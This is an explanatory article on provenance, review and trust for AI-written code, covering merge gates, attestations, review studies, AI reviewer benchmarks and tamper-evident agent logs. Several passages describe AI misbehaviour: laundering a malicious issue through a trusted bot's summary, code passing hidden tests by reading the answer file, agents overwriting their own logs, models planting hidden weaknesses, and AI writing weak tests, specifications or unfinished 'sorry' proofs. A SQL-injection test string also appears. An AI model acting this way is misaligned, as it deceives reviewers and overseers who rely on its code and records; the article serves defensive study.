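GitHub is less cautious about AI-written content when another agent reads it. GitHub Next says the built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot, and content from trusted bots rises to `approved`, the same level as content from the project's owners. The reference documentation doesn't name Copilot. Its example of a trusted bot is Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies, and another GitHub copy of the documentation adds the `github-actions` account.

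These levels depend on which account posted something, regardless of what its author had read. If one agent read a stranger's malicious issue and posted a summary through a trusted bot's account, the summary would be `approved` under the published rules. A second agent could then read the summary, even though the filter had hidden the original issue from it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* is stricter about an agent's stored memory and divides it into separate branches by the trust level of the run.

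AI-written code can also reach `approved` without a trusted bot, because everything in a private repository has that level. Once merged, the code rises to `merged`, the highest level, regardless of who or what wrote it, so that level is only as reliable as the review before the merge.

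## Checking AI-written code before it is merged and released

A label on AI-written code has no effect until a rule depends on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to identify the review decision that a label is meant to influence. Teams usually put such a rule in a *merge gate*, a set of checks that every change must pass before it joins the main branch and, on GitHub, gets the `merged` trust level.

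### An example policy

A gate can read the line-level record, look up how sensitive the changed files are, and ask for more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. The online shop might use these rules, applying every one that matches:

```
sensitive files: search.py, payments/

1. every change
     -> tests pass, and someone other than the author approves
2. AI-written or unlabelled lines in a sensitive file
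     -> the file's named owner also approves
3. AI-written code with AI-written tests
     -> a person adds a test case
4. an AI agent proposes a change to these rules
     -> block
5. anyone edits the change after an approval
     -> the approval lapses
```

Suppose the developer proposes adding the order function to `search.py`, along with tests the assistant wrote. The record marks ten of the twelve lines as AI-written. Her colleague approves the change, but one of the shop's standard tests then enters `x' OR '1'='1` as a customer's name and gets back every customer's orders. The assistant rewrites the query so that the database treats the name only as data, and the test passes.

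The colleague must approve the new version because rule 5 cancelled the first approval. The engineer who owns `search.py` must also approve it, and the developer adds a test for a customer with no orders. The gate then lets the change through. The function's trust level rises, but the record still lists ten AI-written lines.

Rule 2 treats unlabelled lines as AI-written, so a lost label leads to an extra approval instead of letting AI-written code skip a check. The database test runs on every change because people also make the mistake it catches, and running it takes almost no resources. The label is more useful for limiting how many changes the owner has to approve. If almost every change to `search.py` contains AI-written lines, though, rule 2 sends nearly all of them to the owner and the label no longer saves time.

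### Carrying the evidence to a release gate

A release gate checks a finished program, perhaps at a different company, so it needs evidence that can be linked to that program. The open-source framework in-toto defines a common format for such evidence, in records called attestations. Each attestation identifies its subject by a hash and adds a *predicate*, a set of claims in a declared format. A signature links the claims to whoever made them.

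*Predicate Specification (2026)*, a draft from May, proposes a predicate for AI authorship. A shortened version for the order function might be:

```
{
  "subject": [{"digest": {"gitCommit": "9f2c..."}}],
  "predicateType": "dev.pedigree/ai-authorship/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "schemaVersion": "1.0.0",
    "authorship": {"kind": "ai-assisted", "humanShare": 0.17}
  }
}
```

The human share is two lines out of twelve. The draft can also record the model, the agent's instructions, and whether a human approved the result. It describes a whole commit, so the gate still needs the line-level record to find the AI-written lines.

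SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how well a project controls its software. Version 1.0 covered only the build. Its build levels range from 1, where a record of the build exists, to 3, where an isolated build service makes the record hard to forge. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) put out for final comments that November, adds levels for source code:

| Source level | Main requirement |
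|---|---|
| 1 | the project uses version control |
| 2 | the hosting system preserves the history and issues a record of each revision |
| 3 | the hosting system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules |
| 4 | two trusted persons review every change to protected branches |

An April post by SLSA (2025) calls two-party review "a controversial topic" in its community. SLSA's *Source*, which contains the requirements, defines a trusted person as a human, so a review by an AI model can't count as one of the two. None of its roles is specific to AI agents, so the treatment of AI-written code depends on who submits it:

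- If the developer submits the assistant's code as her own change, she counts as one of the two people and needs one reviewer.
- If an agent submits the code from its own account, two people must review it.
- If the organisation makes the agent a "trusted robot", it may exempt the agent from two-party review.

The same twelve lines of code could therefore need two reviewers, one, or none. Under the first arrangement, the developer may have barely read the code, so the colleague would be its only careful reader. The robot exemption suits Dependabot, which SLSA gives as an example. No one person can be able to control a trusted robot's identity or code, but a coding agent also follows its prompt, which one developer can write alone. An agent could therefore meet the definition of a trusted robot and still let that developer bypass review.

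An organisation can add its own claims to SLSA's summary of a revision if their names start with `ORG_SOURCE_`. The shop could define `ORG_SOURCE_AI_OWNER_APPROVED` for revisions that satisfied rule 2. Its release gate would use the program's hash to find the build record, use that to find the commit, and then look for the claim. (SLSA's list of values for reporting a source level stops at 3, so the format has no listed value for level 4.)

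TODO Group (2026) describes a July demonstration that combined in-toto, SLSA and signed identities for AI contributions. A project could require approval from a set number of people, which prevented contributors from merging their own changes. The attestations could still be verified after the code moved to another hosting site.

### Certified procedures

An attestation can show that someone raised the trust level of a change, but not that they had good reason to. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), which drew on bookkeeping. Biba's rules keep untrusted data away from trusted data, but a business routinely has to accept order forms and invoices from strangers.

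In Clark and Wilson's model, *constrained* data must always be valid, and only certified procedures may change it. Anything a user types is *unconstrained*. A procedure that accepts unconstrained data must turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, and whoever certifies the procedure must establish that it does so for every possible input. The model also separates duties by barring the certifier of a procedure from running it, just as a company shouldn't let the same employee order goods and approve the payment.

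The earlier check on `clean_text`, which accepted only changes to spaces, meets this standard, but a code review doesn't, because nobody can certify that a reviewer will reject every faulty change. Separation of duties is easier to apply. Rule 1 prevents an author from being the only approver, and rule 4 prevents an agent from changing the rules that govern its own work.

### Stopping an attacker from steering the decision

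Later research considered how an attacker might exploit an authorised exception. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm (2026)* gives the example `p := u * s`, which releases the product of an untrusted number *u* and a secret *s*. An attacker who sets *u* to 1 learns the secret, while setting it to 0 reveals nothing. Robust declassification, the rule that FIDES can apply to shared secrets, forbids this because it requires that an attacker who interferes learn no more than one who only watches.

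*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) added a matching rule for trust, called *transparent endorsement*. A system may not endorse data that its supplier couldn't have read. The paper uses a sealed-bid auction to show the danger. Alice sends a secret bid of £100. Bob can't read it, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus £1" as his own. If the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, Bob wins by £1 without knowing what Alice bid. *Nonmalleable information flow* combines this rule with robust declassification.

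Hidden tests can fail in the same way. Suppose the shop hides the expected answers from the assistant, but the assistant's code can open the answer file when the tests run. The code could then pass by copying the answers. Passing wouldn't show whether the code works, so the gate should run the code where it can't reach the file.

These formal rules don't cover cases where a misleading summary persuades a reviewer. But the reasoning behind robust declassification applies to endorsement too. If untrusted material can influence the decision to trust it, the trusted label means little.

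### When the AI also writes the tests and the summary

Suppose the assistant also wrote a test for the faulty `sort_orders` function, which sorts names and addresses separately:

```
orders = [Order("Ann", "1 Oak Road"), Order("Bob", "2 Elm Road")]
assert sort_orders(orders) == [("Ann", "1 Oak Road"),
                               ("Bob", "2 Elm Road")]
```

The test passes because the addresses happen to be in the same order as the names. The assistant's summary reads "Sorts orders by customer name; all tests pass". If the colleague relies on the test and the summary, the evidence for approving the code came from the same model that made the mistake. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a model that overlooks a problem while writing the code may overlook it again while writing the test.

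By the join rule, evidence that comes entirely from the assistant is no more trusted than the assistant. Rule 3 therefore adds evidence from another source. If a person changes Ann's address to "9 Oak Road", the function assigns her Bob's address and the test fails. The person has to choose the case independently, because pasting in another test from the assistant would satisfy the gate without adding independent evidence.

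The same question applies to every ground for raising trust:

| Ground | What it establishes | What an AI author might influence |
|---|---|---|
| human review | a named person found the change acceptable | the summary, and how hard the change is to read |
| tests | the code gives the expected results for the cases tried | the cases and the expected results |
| review by another model | another model found no reason to reject the change | the comments and description that the reviewer reads |
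| machine-checked proof | a stated property holds for every input the proof covers | the choice of property and assumptions |

### How carefully people review

Human review is weak evidence if it rarely happens. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, and only other AI tools reviewed most of the rest. The paper's counts imply that a person reviewed only 16% of all the pull requests.

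AI authorship may not be the main reason why many pull requests from AI agents get no human review. In the projects that Duma and colleagues used to compare AI and human authors, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on the agents' work were commands to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human work. Some of the unreviewed changes may never have been merged.

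Reviewers may become less careful as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, for 11,429 reviews in total. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study didn't measure code quality directly.

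Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that 61.1% required more evidence before approving it. It also found that 43.9% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

Experiments have found less difference. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, randomly varying whether the commit message disclosed AI use and whether the author was junior or senior. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings or on the number of comments, although some participants may not have noticed the disclosure. Engineers rated identical code worse when it was attributed to a junior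 author.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements didn't show a more thorough review. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many the participants found.

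In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues summarise, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. They varied the revision's complexity and whether its label said a human or an AI had written it. The label had no clear effect on the developers' decisions, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

Showing reviewers an "AI-written" label at a gate therefore won't necessarily help them catch more faults. It is probably safer to require a specific action, such as adding a test case, and to keep changes small and simple. Better records might help too, but *Who Pays the Review Cost? (2026)* still lists provenance traces among the kinds of evidence that researchers need to test.

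### How well tests and models catch faults

Automated tests apply the same standard every time, but they can be too weak. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests AI agents' fixes for real software problems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 18.6% of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests failed a stricter set.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether AI reviewers could catch such fixes. They gave three Claude models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' corrected labels. The reviewers could read the project and run their own tests, but couldn't see the stricter ones. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings:

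| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Medium | High | Correct changes rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

If one in six incoming changes were wrong, checking them with Opus at high effort would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from about 83% to 91%. That makes Opus useful as an extra check, but too weak to replace the file's owner in rule 2.

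The table may understate how well the models did. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may require something that wasn't in the original problem report, so accepting the change could be reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI review as a gate, but their data and analysis code are public.

Models can also find bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from bugs that people confirmed in real projects. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in open-source code within its five most serious comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. Agents did much worse on a company's private code, where they more often needed to know about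 the wider project. They seldom ran the code they reviewed, and some trusted misleading descriptions of the change. An AI author's inaccurate summary could therefore mislead an AI reviewer as well as a person.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same faults. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. If their misses were independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would be

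265 × (miss rate of model 1) × … × (miss rate of model 8) ≈ 0.05.

All eight missed 23 flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file containing the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who followed that advice could fix the other problem and leave the flaw in place.

Neither benchmark selected its changes for being AI-written, so these rates may not apply to AI-written code. When a model reviews code from a closely related model, a particular concern is that whatever caused a mistake may also cause the reviewer to miss it.

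### Proof and the wrong specification

A *machine-checked proof* is a logical argument that a program has a stated property, written in enough detail for software such as Lean to check every step. A test of `sort_orders` covers one list of orders, while a proof can cover every possible list. If the checker works correctly and the proof's assumptions hold, the program has the property no matter who wrote the code or the proof. A gate could then rely on that property even if the code came from an untrusted author.

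The statement of the property still needs endorsement, though. Someone might ask for a proof that the output of `sort_orders`

- has the names in alphabetical order,
- contains exactly the names in the original orders, and
- contains exactly the addresses in the original orders.

The faulty function satisfies all three requirements, so a valid proof exists even though the parcels go to the wrong people. The specification should also require the output to contain exactly the original *pairs* of names and addresses. If the assistant writes both the specification and the code, it could leave out this requirement for the same reason it made the mistake in the code.

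The team should write the specification or have a person review it independently. This can take much less work than reviewing the code. For example, a complicated sorting algorithm can have the same two-line specification as a simple one. But some goals, such as showing customers a helpful error message, are hard to state precisely enough to prove that the code meets them.

The gate also has to check what the proof assumes. An AI could add an assumption that makes the result trivial, or leave part of the proof unfinished. Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning, so the gate should reject any proof that depends on it.

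## Missing, removed and forged labels

A merge gate is only as reliable as the record it reads. If the ten AI-written lines of the order function were labeled "human", the shop's rule for sensitive files would not send them to the owner of `search.py`. Software bugs and ordinary Git operations can cause such mislabeling. So can people, through carelessness or on purpose, and AI agents with access to their own logs.

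### Careless users

If the developer pastes a function from a browser chatbot into her editor, no coding agent makes the edit, so no hook reports it. A tool such as Git AI may then count the lines as human-written. BlueOptima, which offers a style-based detector, lists this gap in *Two Approaches to Detecting AI-Generated Code* and adds that recording can't identify AI code already in a repository.

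An editor that logs pastes usually couldn't determine whether the pasted lines came from a chatbot, a manual or another project, so the correct label would be "unknown". This labelling works only if every developer uses an editor that keeps such a log. The gate can allow for those who don't by counting a line as human only if a typing record covers it.

### Contributors who hide AI use

A contributor who wants to avoid questions can leave out the tag, and a maintainer can remove it, as at least one kernel maintainer did. No label format can reveal the omission, but a log that somebody else keeps might. One example is a company's record of requests to AI services, which helps only if the contributor used an account or network that the company monitors.

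The shop can still remove the incentive to hide AI use by leaving off the label, because its gate treats unlabelled lines like AI-written ones. A contributor who wants to avoid the extra review has to claim that a person wrote the code. That claim may be false, but if the contributor signed it, an investigator who later finds a chatbot transcript will know who made the false claim.

### Why "nobody used AI" is harder to prove

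One reliable report from the assistant is enough to show that AI wrote line 40, but to show that nobody used AI, the shop would have to control every way text can get into a file, including the clipboard, other computers and the developer's phone.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains the difference with a short proof. If two possible histories leave identical records but a claim is true in only one of them, an auditor who sees only the records must reach the same verdict in both, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". For example, the developer might write the order function herself, or she might read it on her phone and type it in. Her editor logs ordinary typing either way.

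An exam hall with supervised computers and no network comes close to the control needed to prevent AI use. Few software teams would accept those conditions, which still wouldn't rule out AI influence, because a developer may remember what a chatbot told her last week.

Proving that labels are complete is just as hard. Showing that AI wrote only the ten labeled lines requires evidence that it wrote those ten and that it wrote none of the others.

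Zhao's proofs assume that people under audit may omit events from their own records but never invent them. If someone can forge a record, even one that labels content as AI-written may be false.

### Forged labels and signed tags

Anyone can type `Assisted-by: LLM` into a commit message, and anyone with permission to upload a project's Git notes can change them. A forger could make a rival's human-written code look AI-written, or pass off malicious code as a trusted colleague's work. Digital signatures, which C2PA credentials also use, make forgery harder because only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one.

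Morrison (2026), in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, proposes signed commit tags. For the order function, they might be:

```
Acted-By: ~developer
Drafted-With: ~example-model-1
Identity-Signature: ed25519:...
Identity-Key-Id: did:alter:~developer#key-1
```

The developer publishes the matching public key through the internet's domain name system. Models have no keys, so `Drafted-With` is an unverified claim that a person could add to code she wrote by hand.

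According to Morrison, a valid signature shows only that the key's holder vouched for that content at that time. It doesn't show whether the holder wrote or reviewed the code, or which models took part. Software that checks the tags must not treat a missing `Drafted-With` tag as evidence that no AI was involved. It should also distinguish "verified" commits, which have a valid signature, from "claimed" ones, which name a person without proof, and "anonymous" ones, which name nobody.

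The signature covers the *tree hash*, a code computed from all the project's files at that commit, but not the commit message, which contains the tags. Someone could therefore change `Drafted-With` without invalidating the signature. Morrison chose the tree hash so that signatures would survive rebases and squashes, but they survive only if all the files stay the same. A rebase onto a newer version of the project normally brings in other people's changes, which alter the hash. Git's built-in signatures cover the message, but they don't survive any rewriting of the commit.

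### Signed session records

A signature can also cover the whole session in which an agent wrote the code. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for an agent's messages, tool calls, reasoning and results, with the same four contributor types as Agent Trace. With a signed record, the shop's auditor could check that nobody had altered the log of what the assistant read before writing the order function.

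One of the format's goals is to assure readers that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. A slide presented to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, made the stronger claim of "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" (IETF). A signature can't prove that, because whoever controls the recorder can sign a false record. The part of the format that links sessions to lines of code was also unfinished in February, when a working copy of *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) noted that no software yet produced those records.

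Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless renewed. Neither is a standard, and no IETF working group had adopted either by the end of August 2026. Morrison's draft, last revised on 9 August, is intended only as an informational document and expires on 10 February 2027. Birkholz and colleagues released the latest known version of their draft on 31 August and want it to become a standard.

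### Agents that write their own records

The *harness*, the software that runs a model and calls tools for it, normally writes the model's log. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents log to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. An agent that can edit any file on the developer's computer could also overwrite it, because of injected instructions or for another reason.

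A common protection for logs is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so later changes break the chain. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this protection by modifying the harness of aider, a coding agent, to omit one of the model's replies from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times because each log was already false when the harness sealed it.

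Records can also lose information even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, sometimes rejected a model's reply (for instance, because it contained several tool calls at once) without logging the reply or the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

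Even careful readers miss many altered log records. Dai and colleagues made one subtle change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether each record they saw had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

Comparing the log with a second one worked much better. The researchers ran each agent in a sandbox that kept its own log of the messages between harness and model and the programs the agent ran, and they treated anything that appeared in only one log as suspicious. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The result depends on the second log being complete. If an agent could reach a model or change a file without going through the sandbox, that action might not appear in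 either log.

### What a reliable record depends on

The most important requirement is that the agent cannot alter or disable the recorder. The US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by agent systems, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Git AI's hooks run on the developer's computer, so an agent with all the developer's permissions might be able to disable them. The shop could instead confine the agent to a sandbox and run the recorder outside it, under a separate account. The signing key needs the same protection, because an agent that could use it could sign false records in the developer's name.

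The records also need *append-only storage*, where software can add entries but not change or delete them. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) describes a system that publishes a hash of each record on a public blockchain. Anyone can then detect whether the operator later rewrites, back-dates or deletes a record, but not whether the operator made the record up before publishing its hash. Santos estimates the cost at $18 to $35 per 10,000 records, based on a small simulation, and recommends existing free services for anyone who needs only timestamps. The system also publishes the records, so a customer's address in a prompt could become permanently public. A company would need to either encrypt the records or publish only their hashes.

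Neither measure ensures that every event reaches the recorder. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four. Comparing the two reveals the missing entry, but not whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the unlisted email. The shop could similarly compare the commits on its hosting site with its session and typing records, and label any line found in neither set of records "unknown".

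### What "unknown" costs

Labelling every unrecorded line "unknown" is honest, but in an old project almost every line gets that label. Suppose a project has 100,000 lines of code, of which 60,000 were written before 2022, 30,000 between then and the installation of a provenance recorder, and 10,000 since. Even if the recorder has worked perfectly, 90% of the code is "unknown".

Dates can reduce the amount of code whose origin is unknown. For its human-written comparison code, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* preferred code from before a project's first known AI-assisted commit. The shop could similarly label its pre-2022 code "probably human", leaving 30% unknown. It should use the date its server received the code, because the dates in Git commits come from contributors' computers.

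The shop can wait to review each remaining old function until someone changes it, then have a reviewer endorse it and leave its origin as "unknown".

Outside contributors are harder to accommodate because they don't run the shop's recorder. If the shop already reviews strangers' code closely, the label adds little work. In a project like the kernel, where most changes had no tag, much of the burden would fall on contributors who wrote their code by hand but can't prove it. A project could accept a signed statement from a contributor it knows, as long as it records the code as "claimed human" rather than proven.

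### Guessing authorship from style

Detectors that look for the style of AI-written code need no record, so they could help fill these gaps, but they work best when a model wrote everything. In a 2026 competition, the system in Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken's *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) scored an F1 of 0.789 on programming languages and kinds of software absent from its training data, compared with 0.305 for a standard baseline. But every sample was either entirely human-written or entirely AI-generated, according to another team's report, *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026).

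Mixed files are much harder. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tested a new detector and DroidDetect, a detector from 2025 that they retrained on the same data. They set both to flag 1% of the human-written files. The scores below average the F1 for AI-involved files and the F1 for human ones:

| What the AI did | New detector | DroidDetect | Always answering "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
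| wrote the whole file from a description | 86% | 83% | 33% |
| reorganised human code | 63% | 55% | 36% |
| completed a file that a person had begun | 61% | 44% | 39% |
| filled gaps in a human file | 50% | 42% | 40% |

Across all six tests, the new detector found only 48% of the files that contained AI code. On real software, however, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, although the rate was much higher for some programming languages.

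The line-level version did far worse, wrongly flagging 17% of lines in the same old files. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of a project's 10,000 lines. Even if the detector found them all, at that rate it would also flag about 1,560 human-written lines, so at most 39% of its flags would be correct.

*HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) built a test from Python files in which models had rewritten parts of human code. The better of two detectors reached a line-level F1 of at most 0.56. That figure appears to average the scores for AI and human lines. If so, labelling every line "human" would have scored about 0.45. DroidDetect found at least 98% of the AI-written lines, but only because it flagged almost every line. Xu and colleagues reported a higher F1 of 0.625 on these files, but their line-level AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

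The shop could use a file-level detector to choose which unknown files to review first. It shouldn't change a file's label from "unknown" to "human" just because the detector found nothing, since many files with small AI-written parts would then be mislabeled. It also shouldn't accuse a contributor because of highlighted lines, which may well be the contributor's own work.

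## What the records let an overseer do

An incomplete record can still help an overseer who knows roughly how much is missing. The overseer might be the online shop's auditor, a company's security team or a regulator. Three likely uses are finding everything a faulty model wrote, deciding what to review first, and investigating after something has gone wrong.

### Recalling a faulty model's code

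Suppose a company learns that a model its developers used last year sometimes leaves out permission checks. The company wants to inspect every line the model wrote, much as a carmaker recalls every car with a defective brake. The model wrote 50,000 lines that are still in use. The company's tools recorded 80% of them at the time, and 95% of those labels survived later edits. The share the company can find is

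0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76,

so a search returns 38,000 lines and misses 12,000.

The tools never recorded 10,000 of the missed lines, and later edits removed the labels from the other 2,000. Preserving every label would raise the share of lines the company could find only to 80%, whereas recording 95% of lines in the first place would raise it to 90%. Older code is harder to find because more of its labels have been lost. If 5% of the remaining labels disappeared every year, the company could find only 62% of the lines after five years.

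The gap matters more for some faults than for others. If the model left out one permission check per 1,000 lines, the missed code would contain about 12 of these mistakes. A program that searches for missing checks might find them without labels. Labels matter more when nobody knows what to search for, for example if an attacker had trained the model to plant hidden weaknesses. If the model planted five at random, the chance that all five would be in labelled lines is 0.76⁵, or about 25%. The chance would be lower if the model tended to plant them where the recorder wasn't running.

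The company can limit its search for the missed lines by date, because the model can't have written anything before the company's developers had access to it. If the developers have added 60,000 unlabelled lines since then, a full recall means inspecting 98,000 lines to cover the 50,000 that the model wrote. Even that would miss some of the model's influence, such as code that a second model wrote under its own label by imitating one of the first model's flawed functions.

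The faulty model's code is much easier to find if the labels name the model that wrote each line. If they didn't, as with the kernel's short tag, and the faulty model had written a fifth of the company's AI code, four-fifths of the labelled lines would be irrelevant to the search.

### Does the label predict faults?

Reviewers usually don't know of a particular fault to look for, and they don't have time to read everything. An "AI-written" label would help them choose what to read if AI-written code were more likely to be faulty.

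In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues searched GitHub for commits with explicit signs of AI use, such as an agent's account name, its email address or a line naming it as co-author. They analysed 302,579 commits by five assistants in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars each. They ran automatic code checkers on each changed file before and after the commit. If a problem appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed, they attributed it to the commit.

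| Type of problem | Number introduced | Commits that introduced any |
|---|---|---|
| code smells (working code that is hard to maintain) | 432,748 | 25,740 |
| correctness problems | 28,931 | 1,650 |
| security problems | 22,687 | 5,142 |

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any problem that the checkers could detect. Someone reading these commits at random would get through about 180 before reaching one with a correctness problem, so it would be much quicker to run the checkers. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. About 23% of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked were still in the latest version of the software. (In a manual check of 99 reported problems, about 86% were real.)

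These numbers don't show whether AI-written code is riskier, because the study didn't compare it with human-written code. Liu and colleagues left out that comparison because developers often use AI without declaring it, so the unlabelled commits might contain AI code too.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* compared AI code, identified by comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", with older human code of similar size in the same project and language. A security checker raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52. But developers changed the AI code more often over the following 90 days, mostly because a small part of it needed repeated changes.

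Both studies cover only declared AI use, which may not be typical of all AI use. A developer who writes "generated by ChatGPT" above a function may be more careful than most, or may be warning colleagues about code she doesn't trust. Suppose developers declare a fifth of their AI commits, and 9% of those introduce a problem. The overall rate would be 13.8% if 15% of undeclared AI commits introduce a problem, but 5.8% if only 5% do.

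Google's records avoid this bias because its editing tools log the origin of code as people work. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* covers 3.52 million changes between April 2025 and April 2026. The AI-written C++ copied data unnecessarily more often, and used loops where an optimised library function would have been better. It took more effort to review and increased the use of computing resources by 5% to 8%. Here the label did predict a particular weakness, which Google could act on. In a test on 50 functions, telling the model about these weaknesses cut the targeted warnings by 11.1%.

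Studies that follow code over time have found slightly better results for AI than for humans. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain commits that later caused bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. However, agents may get easier tasks, and revert rates leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

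These results show that the label "AI-written" is a poor guide to where the faults are. A reviewer with limited time would probably do better to start with sensitive files and the checkers' warnings.

### When most code is AI-written

The label also becomes less useful as more code has it. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its October filing for its stock-market listing, said Claude writes 90% of Claude's code. The figure depends on what a company counts. Earlier in the year, The Decoder reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's products, and more than 90% including scripts and experiments, by Anthropic leaders' estimate. At Google, the AI share was nearly 70% by April 2026, counting only code whose origin the company had recorded.

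Information theory measures how much a label narrows things down. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share *p* of the lines is AI-written, a yes-or-no label on each line carries an average of

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is 1 bit when AI wrote half the lines and 0.47 bits when it wrote 90%.

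Suppose a fraction *p* of the lines in a codebase are AI-written, and these are twice as likely to be faulty as human-written ones. A reviewer has time to read only a small part of the code. If she uses the records to read only AI-written lines, she will find, on average, 2/(1 + *p*) times as many faults as if she chose lines at random.

| Share of lines that AI wrote | Bits per label | Extra faults found by reading only AI-written lines |
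|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 82% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 33% |
| 70% | 0.88 | 18% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.5% |

The label carries the same number of bits whether 10% or 90% of the code is AI-generated, but it helps the reviewer far more at 10%, because the reviewer then has only a small part of the code to read. At 90%, the reviewer still has to read most of it.

### What finer labels add

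A real set of declarations shows how much detail can help. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the AI-use statements of 160 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that requires them. No statement reported using no AI, so a yes-or-no label would have carried no information at all. The researchers sorted 159 of the papers by the most that AI had done:

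| Most that AI did | Papers |
|---|---|
| helped with the writing | 61 |
| helped with code | 37 |
| helped with the research itself | 37 |
| did research work largely on its own | 24 |

Applying the same formula to four categories gives about 1.9 bits per paper.

Software labels can gain detail in a similar way. Suppose AI wrote 90% of a company's lines, divided equally among three models. Naming the model on each AI-written line raises the average from 0.47 bits to

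0.47 + 0.9 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.90.

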